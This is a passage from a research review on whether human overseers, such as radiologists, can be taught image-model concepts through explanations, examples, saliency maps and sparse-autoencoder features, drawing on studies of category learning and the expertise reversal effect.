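In *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning*, Do and Thomas (2023) applied the distinction to six pairs of easily confused rocks. In three pairs, a feature that people can name separates the rocks at least fairly well. For example, anthracite has rough, layered surfaces and obsidian has smooth, scalloped ones. Do and Thomas treated the other three pairs as information-integration categories. In the first experiment, 392 people studied labelled pictures of all 12 rocks, some with key words underneath. They then identified new rocks from a list of 12 names, so guessing would be right about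 8% of the time.

| Rocks (pictures grouped by category) | Labels only | Labels and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based pairs | 42% | 47% |
| Information-integration pairs | 31% | 28% |

Only the improvement on the rule-based pairs was statistically significant. Two more experiments, each with over 300 people, used only the information-integration rocks, and descriptions again produced no reliable gain. The descriptions did make people more confident that they could identify new rocks (2.77 versus 2.59 on a four-point scale in one experiment, and 2.70 versus 2.53 in the other).

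The order of the pictures affected accuracy more than the descriptions did. When Do and Thomas mixed the categories instead of showing one at a time, accuracy without descriptions rose from 42% to 51% on the rule-based rocks. In the second experiment, it rose from 40% to 50% on the information-integration rocks. Mixing probably helps because people see easily confused rocks close together and notice how they differ.

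These results agree with Ashby and Maddox, but they can be explained without two learning systems. Do and Thomas chose the information-integration pairs largely because the features in their descriptions didn't separate the rocks. A description like that can't help anyone tell the rocks apart, whether people have one learning system or two. A fairer test would accurately describe a combination of features that does separate the categories, for instance by telling people to give darkness and grain size equal weight.

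### The case for a single system

Critics of the two-system view argue that a single process can learn both kinds of category. On this account, information-integration categories are harder mainly because people have to attend to more properties. Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel, in *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, modelled how novices learn rocks with one such process. An exemplar model stores every labelled example it has met and compares each new item with all of them. In the usual version, with two categories A and B, it works like this:

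distance = w₁ · (difference in feature 1) + w₂ · (difference in feature 2) + …

similarity = e^(−c · distance)

probability of answering A = (total similarity to A examples) / (total similarity to all examples)

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on represent how much attention each feature gets, and c represents how quickly similarity falls with distance. If all the attention goes to tilt, the model behaves as if it were following the rule about steepness. If tilt and width share the attention, the model can learn the combination. A model of this type accounted well overall for how accurately people classified the different rocks and which ones they mixed up. Rock learning therefore gives little reason to assume that the brain has two systems, though this doesn't prove that it has only one.

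The evidence from feedback is also in dispute. On the two-system view, feedback on one's own answers should matter much more for information-integration categories than for rule-based ones. Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2015), whom Kang and colleagues cite, report that feedback can work better than passive study for both.

In an exemplar model, as in the reweighting account, a description can help by directing attention to the right features sooner, and the rest of the learning comes from the examples. Brooks and Hannah (2006) similarly argue that the loose rules experts give beginners mainly serve to focus perceptual learning rather than to define the category. Even when people had the rule from the start, their decisions about new items depended more on familiar-looking features than on unfamiliar-looking ones that satisfied the rule equally well.

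If this is right, a description's success depends mostly on whether it picks out features that separate the categories and that the learner can find in the picture. This explains the chick and rock results at least as well as the number of learning systems does. It is also more practical, because a teacher can check in advance whether a description meets both conditions.

### What this predicts for concepts without names

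A researcher who finds a concept vector without using human labels can score any image on the concept but has no words for it. Some teachers in the game were in a similar position, because they could see which objects were good but not their colours or shapes. Those teachers did better by demonstrating than by writing, so examples are the natural way to start teaching an unnamed concept. As in the game, learners are likely to settle on something simpler that usually goes with the concept. To prevent this, the training set should include many images on which the simpler idea gives the wrong answer, and it should mix the categories so that confusable images appear together. Counterfactual images are the extreme case, since the two images in a pair differ as little as possible.

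Somebody may still be able to describe the concept in words, as Biederman did after Carlson circled the beads. This probably works only if the concept is visible in a particular part of the image. Nobody could circle the cue for race in an X-ray, because it seems to be spread over most of the picture.

If researchers do find a description, they can test it before teaching it to anyone. They have people score a few hundred new images on the stated features alone, sort the images by those scores, and compare the result with the true categories. If 80% of the images are sorted correctly, a trainee who follows the description faithfully can't do better than 80%, or a d′ of about 1.7 without bias, and any further improvement will have to come from labelled examples. If the sorting is little better than chance, the trainees are better off without the description, because it may make them more confident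 without making them more accurate, as happened with the rocks.

Many model concepts may not depend mainly on one visible feature, since a concept vector can combine hundreds of activations. For a concept spread over many weak cues, the evidence from rocks and mammograms suggests that people would need a great many labelled examples and might still learn little. An explanation could then, at most, direct their attention to the cues that carry the most weight.

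## Do explanations that help beginners hold back experts?

The people who learned to classify rocks, chicks and imaginary vehicles were nearly all beginners, but many overseers will be professionals, such as radiologists. Guidance that helps beginners learn can cause advanced learners to learn less than they would without it, which educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, advanced learners usually still outscore beginners, with or without the guidance.

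Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains the effect with cognitive load theory. People can hold only a few new pieces of information in working memory at once. Long-term memory has no such limit and stores organised patterns, called schemas, that let a person treat many details as one. For example, anyone who knows that 25 × 4 is 100 can work out 25 × 25 × 4 in their head.

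A beginner has no schema for the task and has to search for an answer by trial and error, which fills working memory and leaves little room for learning. Guidance substitutes for the missing schema. An advanced learner already has the schema, so the guidance restates what they know. If they can't ignore it, they have to match it against their own knowledge, which takes up working memory they could have used to learn something new.

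### Wiring diagrams and drilling charts

Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller first showed the reversal in 1998 with electrical wiring diagrams. New trainees learned best when explanations were embedded in the diagrams, but after extensive training they learned better from the diagrams alone.

*When using sound with a text or picture is not beneficial* (Kalyuga, 2000) describes each stage of their next experiment, which used a chart that machinists read to find the right speed for a drill or lathe. Some learners saw the chart with a heading for each step. When they clicked on a heading, they heard an explanation, such as how to find the range of cutting speeds for bronze, while the program highlighted or animated the relevant part of the chart. The other learners saw only the chart. Everyone took a multiple-choice test and rated how hard the instructions were to understand.

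At first, the learners with only the chart did very poorly and found their version harder to follow. After everyone practised intensively on a computer, the two groups scored similarly. After more practice, the learners with only the chart scored higher and found their version easier.

In this last stage, the spoken explanation started automatically and ran without a break, and both groups had the same 45 seconds, so the experienced learners couldn't skip it. Kalyuga concludes that such learners should be able to turn explanations off. The experiment doesn't show that an explanation they could ignore would have done any harm. The speech may not have been the only thing that hindered them, because the chart-only version also lacked the headings, highlights and animations.

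The "experts" in these experiments had a few weeks of training on a narrow task. Kalyuga uses the word for anyone who can do a specific kind of task fluently, and accepts that a preschool child could therefore be an expert at paper folding. A radiologist's expertise takes years to build and covers many tasks.

### How often does guidance do harm?

Kalyuga's review compares studies by effect size (d), which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. This is different from the sensitivity measure d′. In this selection from the review, a positive d means that people did better with the extra guidance.

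| Extra guidance | Beginners (number of people) | Advanced learners (number of people) |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedded in wiring diagrams, fault-finding test | 1.89 (17) | −0.88 (30) |
| Spoken explanation of a drilling chart | 1.18 (30) | −0.62 (38) |
| Icons in a simulation of gases | 1.60 (64) | −1.39 (63) |
| Worked examples in geometry | 1.20 (21) | −0.36 (21) |
| Worked examples for database software | 0.91 (17) | −0.31 (15) |
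| Interactive overviews of a text | 1.17 (46) | 0.38 (46) |

Some of the negative estimates are too imprecise to show harm on their own. The database study had only 15 advanced learners, so the standard error of the effect is about 0.5, and the estimate of −0.31 is compatible with harm, no effect or a modest benefit. A result like this supports the claim that guidance helps advanced learners less than beginners, but not that it sets them back. The interactive overviews helped both groups.

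The gas simulation showed school students how temperature, pressure and volume are related. Adding icons, such as a burner for temperature, helped students who knew little science. The icons hindered students who knew more when the lesson covered two of the three quantities at a time, but helped everyone when it covered all three together. Kalyuga attributes this to the harder lesson overloading even the knowledgeable students. If so, guidance should do expert overseers little harm when the material is also hard for them, as a model's unfamiliar category probably would be.

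Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a much larger meta-analysis in 2025, which pooled 176 effect sizes from 60 studies. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a summary for teachers from Learning and the Brain, people with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support (d = 0.505), and people with more prior knowledge learned more with little support (d = 0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with a lot of support outscored about 69% of beginners with little support, and the average advanced learner with little support outscored about 67% of advanced learners with a lot.

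This is better evidence of harm than any of the small studies because it draws on nearly 6,000 people. The benefit to beginners is less than half as large as in the wiring and drilling experiments. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies were in primary schools. Malamed, in *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*, adds that helping beginners made more difference than withholding help from experts. A trainer who is unsure how much someone knows should therefore lean slightly towards explaining.

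A trainer can't tell from the averages when to stop explaining. Prior knowledge and support both come in degrees, as Learning and the Brain points out, so there is no fixed point at which a learner becomes an expert.

### Overload or loss of motivation

Unneeded explanations may also bore people or make them feel they have lost control of their learning. The Chartered College of Teaching describes evidence for both this view and the cognitive-load view. In one experiment, people read extracts from Shakespeare with or without line-by-line explanations. The explanations helped novices but hindered Shakespeare experts, who couldn't help checking them against their own interpretations and reported a higher mental load. In another, university students kept learning journals, some with prompts about what to write. The prompts helped at first, but later in the semester they made no difference to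 learning, and the students who received them were less motivated and put in less effort.

Questionnaires can't easily separate explanations based on cognitive load from those based on motivation. According to Kuldas, Satyen and colleagues (2014), in *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning*, researchers measure both by asking people to rate how difficult a task seems. A student who calls a lesson difficult may be overloaded or may have stopped trying.

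*The expertise reversal effect* (2011) reports an experiment on whether cognitive load or motivation better explains why instruction that helps beginners can hold back experts. In it, 104 students learned about gradient descent, a method for finding the best value of a mathematical function. Half first had a lesson that made them relative experts. The students then watched animations with or without explanatory text. The text raised the novices' scores and lowered the experts' scores, both for remembering the material and applying it. Differences in cognitive load seemed to explain this better than differences in overall motivation, although the load measure partly overlapped with students' ratings of how likely they were to succeed.

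This supports the cognitive load explanation, at least for short lessons. But the students spent only about half an hour on the material, and the experts among them had arrived as novices, so they had little time to get bored and no professional pride to hurt. A radiologist with 20 years' experience may well react differently to an explanation of what a lung looks like.

McNamara and colleagues, whose 1996 experiment Kalyuga reviews, suggested a third explanation, that knowledgeable readers think harder when they have to fill gaps in a text themselves. These readers answered some kinds of question about a science text better when its explanation had gaps, but they did better with the fuller version on questions that only required them to reproduce the text. A trainer could therefore get opposite results from the same lesson, depending on whether people have to repeat the explanation or use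 it on the test.

### Does the effect extend to perception?

In most of this research, people learned school or technical subjects, such as geometry and circuit design, and were tested on whether they could solve problems or understand a text. *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks* (2013) notes that researchers had mainly studied highly structured tasks. Learning to see a difference may not follow the same pattern, because a person can't work out what a tumour looks like from general principles.

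In *Improving learning from animated soccer scenes*, novices learned more from still pictures of play and experts learned more from animations. Trainee teachers in an earlier study learned categories better by classifying examples than by observing them, but first-year undergraduates did not. *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* suggests expertise reversal as a possible reason, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

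The most relevant experiments gave radiographers and radiologists information about where people look. Donovan, Manning and Crawford's *Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements* tested ten people at each of four levels: complete novices, first-year radiography students, second-year students and experts, most of them radiologists. Participants searched 30 chest X-rays for small growths called nodules. After searching each X-ray, half the participants saw it again for ten seconds with their own eye movements drawn on it, and with larger circles where they had looked for longer. They then searched it again. The other half searched it a second time without seeing their eye movements.

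First-year students improved by 8.4% after seeing their eye movements, while experts did not benefit. But first-year students who simply looked again without this feedback improved by 5.3%, so the eye movements may have added little. With five people per group, the study was too small to show whether the benefit depended on expertise. In an earlier study of wrist fractures, which are easier to spot, Donovan and colleagues found that the same kind of feedback made experts and second-year students worse. The difference between the two studies resembles the gas simulation result, where guidance hindered knowledgeable students only on the easier material.

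Litchfield, Ball and colleagues (2010) tested for expertise reversal in *Viewing Another Person's Eye Movements Improves Identification of Pulmonary Nodules*. They recruited 24 first-year radiography students and 24 radiographers with at least five years' experience. Before searching some of the X-rays, participants watched a 20-second recording of someone else's eye movements. Both groups did better with a recording than without one, even when the eye movements were a novice's. Litchfield and colleagues had expected an expert's eye movements to help the students and perhaps disrupt the experienced radiographers. In a second experiment, only the novices consistently benefited from an expert's eye movements.

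So the guidance sometimes helped experienced people less, but it didn't clearly harm them. Neither study tested learning, because participants searched each X-ray just after seeing guidance about it, and nobody tested them later on new X-rays without guidance. The experienced radiographers also weren't specialists in chest X-rays.

### Experts who are beginners at the model's categories

Expertise reversal depends on what a person knows about the particular task. An ophthalmologist knows a great deal about retinas, but if she can't tell a man's retina from a woman's, an explanation of the difference won't repeat anything she already knows. She should therefore benefit from it about as much as a layperson would. Ophthalmologists and novices who trained on this distinction did improve about equally, but the same result would be expected if expertise reversal didn't apply to perception at all.

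The prediction changes for background information. A layperson may need to learn what the optic disc is and how to find it, but the ophthalmologist already knows. Trainers should let her skip that part. They should decide what she needs from a pre-test on the category itself, rather than from her job title, and withdraw the explanation of the category as she learns it. In the research on learning journals, students whose prompts gradually disappeared as they improved did better than students who kept receiving them.

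A category that partly overlaps with one the expert already uses is likely to cause more trouble. Suppose a model has a concept that resembles a familiar sign of disease but has a different boundary. Kalyuga argues that people tend to fall back on well-established knowledge, even when it is wrong for the task, because this takes less effort than building something new. Unlike a layperson, the expert already has a boundary to fall back on. The expert has to reconcile it with the model's, much as the Shakespeare experts did with the notes, and may decide that the model is mistaken, as some grandmasters did when they considered and rejected AlphaZero's move.

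Leaving out the explanation wouldn't solve this, because the expert doesn't know where the new boundary lies. Showing her cases where the old and new categories give different answers, along with the correct answers, would probably help more. Some of the extra effort is also worth keeping, because an overseer who checks an explanation against her own knowledge may notice that it is wrong, even though cognitive load theory treats such checking as a distraction from learning.

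To test these predictions, an experimenter would need experts and laypeople who all start near chance, with half of each group studying explanations and half studying only labelled examples. The experiment would measure whether explanations help the experts less than the laypeople. If that difference were as large as in the 2025 meta-analysis, about 0.93 standard deviations, the experiment would need roughly 36 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. It would therefore need about 72 professionals, whereas Donovan and colleagues had ten.

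## Can people recognise a model's concept once it has been explained to them?

An experiment like that would also need explanations to teach from. Researchers can make several kinds from an image model, and each gives a learner something different.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affect a model's score. In one of the simplest methods, occlusion, a researcher covers a patch of a photograph with a grey square, records how far the model's score for "wolf" falls, and repeats this across the picture. The patches that cause the biggest falls get the brightest colours. Other methods calculate how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each pixel. A map can show a learner that the ears matter, but not whether their shape, colour or angle is what matters.

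Prototypes and feature visualisations show what a concept looks like. To find prototypes, a researcher runs thousands of photographs through the model and keeps those that most strongly activate the unit of interest. To make a feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image activates the unit as strongly as possible. The resulting image often looks unlike any photograph.

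### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

A concept vector is a tool for choosing teaching material, not something to show a learner. Once a researcher has fitted a vector c from labelled examples, they can score any image by multiplying each of its activations by the matching entry in c and adding up the results:

score = a · c = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ

Suppose a layer has three activations and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, −0.8, 0). An image with activations (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.8. An image with activations (1.0, 1.5, 3.0) scores 0.6 − 1.2 + 0 = −0.6. The first image expresses the concept more strongly, although the second has larger activations overall. A teacher can rank a whole collection this way and use the top images as prototypes and the borderline ones as hard practice cases.

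The vector depends heavily on the labelled images used to fit it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two photo collections to fit separate vectors for the same 32 everyday concepts in the same network. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts fairly well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. A vector that detects "ceiling" well is therefore not necessarily the one the model relies on, and prototypes chosen with it may reflect quirks of one photo collection.

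Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. Researchers first used them to interpret language models, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is one of several papers that apply them to images. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts another network's activations into a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the equations, which look like this without the constant terms:

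z = σ(Wa)

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

W is a table of learned weights, and σ is a function that sets many of the results to zero. Each z is the strength of one feature, and each d is that feature's direction in activation space, in effect a concept vector that nobody had to label. Training keeps the rebuilding error small and most features at zero. Chiaburu and colleagues' autoencoders had 12,288 features for networks with a few hundred activations per image patch, and one type used only about 100 features at a time.

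The researcher now has thousands of unnamed features, and usually guesses what each one represents from the images that activate it most. Those images can be misleading. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two features that respond to the same regions of nearly identical images, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. A learner who studied only those images couldn't tell which of the two concepts they were supposed to learn.

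### Tests of predicting the model

The best-known test of saliency maps measured whether people could learn to predict a model's answers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the 723 who passed the study's checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs labelled with the model's answer and then predicted its answer for seven new ones. Some people saw saliency maps during training, made by one of six methods, but nobody saw a map during the test. Participants could still look back at the training photographs while making their predictions.

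One control group saw no maps, which makes it a labelled-examples control, except that the labels were the model's answers rather than the true labels. Another group saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture and did not depend on the model.

The three tasks used different models. The first model told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families whose leaves can't be told apart by shape. The third often confused two species of fox. Maps helped most with the huskies. In the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM, the best kind of map, predicted the model's answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. Some maps also helped with the leaves, but none helped with the foxes.

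In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with 465 people and concept-based explanations. They replaced the leaves, which were no longer available, with otters and beavers. Their own method finds the few features that are enough to reproduce the model's answer, then looks for a region of the image that switches a feature off when blurred. Learners saw a box around that region. The table gives each group's average accuracy divided by that of the group with no explanations, so 1 means no benefit.

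| Task | Unrelated map | Best explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves (Colin and colleagues) | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Leaves (Colin and colleagues) | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Foxes (Colin and colleagues) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Huskies and wolves (Geng and colleagues) | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Otters and beavers (Geng and colleagues) | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Foxes (Geng and colleagues) | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Colin and colleagues conclude from the unrelated maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is thin. Accuracy fell slightly in two of their three tasks and rose slightly in the other. Geng and colleagues found small falls in the same two tasks, but neither was statistically significant. An irrelevant map plausibly does a little harm, since the pattern appeared in both studies, but the effect is much smaller than the benefit of a good map in the husky task.

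Geng and colleagues' new method also did less well than the table suggests. It was significantly better than no explanation only for the huskies. With the otters and beavers, people without explanations already correctly predicted the model's output 84% of the time after the first session, which left little room for improvement, and only 18 people tested the new method.

To find out why nothing worked for the foxes, Colin and colleagues first checked whether the maps were unfaithful. The usual test of faithfulness deletes the pixels that a map marks as important and measures how far the model's score drops. Maps that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less. The maps tended to fail when the marked regions looked similar in the two categories. If a map marks the ears of both foxes and the ears look alike to the learner, the learner still has to find the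 difference. This is a correlation across three tasks that also differed in other ways, but it agrees with the rock experiments, in which highlighting worked best when the highlighted feature reliably separated the categories.

In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) takes this as a reason to show people what the model responds to as well as where. One result was CRAFT, a method that automatically extracts a model's concepts and estimates each one's importance. Geng and colleagues included CRAFT in their experiment, and it gave no advantage in any task (0.89, 1.00 and 0.92). However, they presented every method's concepts as boxes on photographs to make the comparison fair. A box mostly shows where to look, so the experiment may have hidden what CRAFT was meant to add.

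### Which pictures convey a concept?

A more direct test is whether people can predict the activation of a single unit inside the network, rather than the network's final answer. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) gave people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time (a d′ of about 1.3) when the references were feature visualisations. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when the references were ordinary photographs that activated the unit. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for feature visualisations and was again higher for photographs.

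People can learn something about a unit from pictures alone, and a teacher should probably start with real photographs. But the reference images were visible during the test, so people could match pictures without learning anything lasting. The test also used photographs at the two extremes of activation, while an overseer would mostly see cases in between.

Gu and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on sparse-autoencoder features, using a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in place of people. For each of 1,000 features, they picked five pairs of photographs that the network represented as similar overall but that activated the feature to very different degrees. On bird photographs with one of the two networks they studied, the language model picked the right photograph 63% of the time from a written description of the feature and 66% of the time from the images that activated it most.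 Adding images that barely activated the feature raised the 66% to 73%.

The researchers also tested edited images, which they made by turning a feature up or down inside the network and using a second network to convert the altered activations back into a picture. In one case, the ordinary examples suggested a feature for pale tail feathers, but it could also have been for a tail pose or for birds in flight. In the edited images, the tail turned bright white as the feature increased, which showed that it was for pale feathers. Adding edited images to the other examples raised accuracy on the birds to 75%, and improved accuracy somewhat in seven of the eight combinations of network and photo collection. However, the edits moved the activation of single features in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

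Nobody seems to have repeated this test with human learners, and people may not show the same pattern. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) compared 14 AI models with the human participants in five earlier studies of explanations. They argue that a model can rank explanations in the same order as people do, even if its scores are wrong, as long as the differences between the explanations are larger than the differences in its errors. By that reasoning, the ten-point gap between written descriptions and contrasting examples is more likely to hold for people than the two-point gain from edited images. The ten-point gap would also fit the earlier evidence that learners need examples that rule out simpler ideas. Kenny and colleagues don't think that tests on AI models can replace experiments with people.

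### Naming a concept is easier than applying it

Chiaburu and colleagues tested people on sparse-autoencoder features, but with only 16 participants and two features. Participants saw five bird photographs, each divided into 16 squares. Each square had a number from 0 to 2 showing how strongly a feature responded there. Participants wrote down what they thought the feature detected, then filled in the numbers on ten new photographs, half of which activated the feature strongly.

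Most people worked out that one feature responded to branches and the other to water. Applying these ideas was harder. The average correlation between people's numbers and the real ones was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be perfect. Gemma, a language model made by Google, scored 0.66 and 0.88 using only written captions of the squares. The human averages leave out five people whose descriptions were missing or too vague, so they probably overstate how well people in general would do.

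The correlation of 0.51 for branches may be low because the feature responds to something narrower than the word suggests, rather than because people are bad at spotting branches. Gemma's description mentioned rough texture, knots and twists seen in close-up. In the water photographs, one participant saw a clear difference between squares marked 0 and 1 but couldn't tell 1 from 2. Seven people recognised all or nearly all of the test photographs that didn't activate the feature at all, and they had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

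When a learner being taught a model's concept says "branches", both teacher and learner may think the lesson is over, even though the learner has only matched the feature to the nearest idea they already had. This matters little if the feature is for branches, but if the concept differs from every familiar one, a familiar name leaves out the difference the learner needs to understand. Testing whether people can apply the concept to new images would reveal the problem, whereas asking them to describe it would not.

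Researchers can't run an experiment on each of 12,288 features, so they would like to pick out the teachable ones automatically, but they don't yet have a reliable way to do so. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several measures of interpretability across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and photo collection. One measures how closely a feature's most-activating images resemble each other, and another measures how well a language model can predict the feature's activations from a description. These two were not correlated, and neither correlated strongly with measures of the autoencoder's structure. The language model's scores did correlate with people's across 14 images (0.62), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

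### How many concepts can people use?

A model's answer usually depends on many concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well 125 people could use explanations that list many concepts for a network that classifies scenes. An explanation for "bedroom" might add 4.2 points if the photograph contains a bed and subtract 1.5 if it contains a coffee table. Participants in three groups saw ten photographs, ticked the concepts present in each, and chose which of four scenes the model would predict. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene.

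| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model predicted correctly | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 65% | 17 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 63% | 28 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 64% | 46 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60% | 12 seconds |

These were ordinary things such as beds and sofas, and people still missed more than a quarter of them with the shortest list. However, the recognition figures are hit rates, so they may have fallen partly because people ticked fewer boxes as the lists grew, not because they recognised less. Nobody can convert the figures to d′ without the false-alarm rates.

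The predictions for the concept groups came from adding up the points for the concepts each person ticked. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which ticking the concepts perfectly would give the model's answer, so people lost about 35 percentage points purely through mistakes in recognising concepts. The concept groups did slightly better than the group with example photographs, but scores varied so much between people that the difference could easily be chance.

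Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit reflects participants' preferences more than their performance, since they predicted about as accurately with 32 concepts as with 8. When they could choose to see more concepts in exchange for a more accurate explanation, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The participants also had no practice. Radiologists learn far more than 32 signs of disease, but they learn them over years and don't run through a complete checklist for every scan. The experiment is better evidence of how much people can take in from a screen than of how much they could eventually learn.

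Short lists also have a drawback, because they can leave out concepts the model needs. Yeh and colleagues describe a measure called completeness, which is the share of a model's accuracy, beyond guessing, that remains when only the concept scores for each image are known. In their extreme example, the model outputs yes when an odd number of properties are present. Someone who can recognise every property but one will do no better than chance, because the missing one can always flip the answer. Real models probably depend less on any single concept, but a teacher who cuts a long list down to eight concepts should measure how much of the model's accuracy is lost.

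The concepts may also be harder to recognise than the category they explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise objects from a network's activations, and these were much worse at recognising objects than the scene network was at recognising scenes. For instance, "bathroom" was easier to recognise than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub". The gap was even larger for bird species. These results are about classifiers, and people may well recognise the objects easily. But they give a reason to doubt that the network recognises a bathroom by first finding the toilet, and therefore that a lesson built on such objects would teach the network's distinction.

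### Knowing what the model will answer

Most of these experiments scored people on whether they agreed with the model. For the husky task, Colin and colleagues chose photographs so that the model was wrong about half of them. Someone who learned to predict the model perfectly would therefore name the right animal only half the time, no better than guessing. This suited the experiment's purpose, which was to test whether people could discover the model's reliance on the background. Colin and colleagues deliberately left out the true labels, and Geng and colleagues told participants to focus on the AI's behaviour rather than on what they thought was correct.

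Being able to predict a model's answers is useful to an overseer who can already tell whether they are right. Someone who can tell huskies from wolves, and has learned that the model relies on snow, will know to check its answers on huskies in snow. Someone who can't tell the animals apart gains much less, because they can predict that the model will answer "wolf" but have no way of knowing whether to believe it. The radiologist who can't see race in an X-ray would be in this position even if she could predict the network's every answer.

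Kenny and colleagues use the term "knowledge extraction" for explanations that teach people to do a task on their own. They give the example of a study by Warren and colleagues that taught people about blood alcohol. The study's labels came from a standard formula, so predicting the formula's output was the same as getting the right answer. On new cases, people who had seen counterfactual explanations were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 59.0% for a control group.

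When a network makes mistakes, agreeing with it differs from being correct, and an experimenter can measure both by scoring each answer twice, once against the model and once against the truth. The most informative items are the ones the model gets wrong, because a trainee who has only copied the model will get nearly all of these wrong too. The test needs many such items, because if a model is 90% accurate, a random set of 100 images will contain only about ten of its mistakes, and a trainee guessing between two categories would get seven or more of those ten right about one time in six.

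## Do explanations from image models teach beginners to tell categories apart?

Other experiments have taught people real categories and scored their answers against the correct labels. They belong to a field called machine teaching, in which an algorithm chooses examples or explanations to change what a learner knows. The algorithm starts with a rule, or a network that has learned one, and looks for examples that would teach the rule to a person or another program. This is the reverse of machine learning, which starts with examples and looks for a rule that fits them.

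To choose well, the algorithm needs a good model of how the learner will interpret the examples. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) explain in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* that a teacher network and a student network trained together can settle on a private code, such as a picture of a giraffe meaning "dog", from which the student learns but a person would not. They therefore trained the student on random examples first, froze it, and then trained the teacher to pick examples for it. To teach "red", this teacher might show a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, which have only their colour in common. In 87% of its pairs, the two examples shared only the properties that defined the concept, compared with 36% of random pairs and none of the pairs from networks trained together.

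The examples also helped people a little. Eighty people saw two examples of each of ten such concepts and then judged new shapes. They were right 76% of the time if the teacher network had picked the examples and 71% if the examples were random. In another experiment, with 60 people, each concept was a set of lines whose lengths clustered around two values. People got credit for a concept only if they judged five test lines correctly, which they did for 18% of concepts with the teacher's examples and 8% with random ones. Many seem to have assumed that lengths between the two examples also belonged, whereas the student network had learned in training that every concept had two clusters.

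### Showing people where to look

Everyone in those experiments could already see colour and length. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, taught people less familiar categories, including eye diseases. They built on an earlier algorithm called STRICT, which treats the learner as someone who holds one possible rule at a time and switches to another when an image contradicts it. After a set of teaching images T, the probability of switching to a rule h is proportional to:

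P(h) × 1/(1 + e^(α · s₁)) × 1/(1 + e^(α · s₂)) × …

P(h) is how likely the learner was to pick the rule at the start. The formula multiplies this by one factor for each teaching image that the rule gets wrong, where s is how confidently the rule gives the wrong answer. Mac Aodha and colleagues set α to 0.5, so a mistake with a confidence of 2 cuts the rule's weight to 27% of its previous value, while one with a confidence of 0.2 cuts it only to 48%. An image therefore teaches most when the learner might hold rules that are confidently wrong about it. The algorithm picks images one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the learner's expected mistakes.

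Mac Aodha and colleagues' own algorithm, EXPLAIN, adds a saliency map to each teaching image. It favours images that are typical of their category and whose maps highlight a small, clear region. About 40 online workers tried each version of the training. They classified 20 images and saw the correct label after each one. Some also saw the image alternate with its saliency map every half-second. All the workers then classified 20 new images without feedback.

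Two of the groups saw randomly chosen labelled images and differed only in whether they also got the maps, so the group without maps shows how much people learn from labelled examples alone. The maps raised accuracy from 51% to 63% on eye scans, from 47% to 59% on handwritten Chinese characters, and from 65% to 67% on butterflies. With 40 people per group and 20 test questions each, the difference between groups has a standard error of at least 2.4 points from luck alone, so the butterfly result may be due to chance. The eye scans were all aligned the same way, which helped the network mark the diseased part precisely, whereas the butterflies appeared in varied poses and settings. People could move on whenever they liked after two seconds, so they may also have spent longer looking at images that came with maps.

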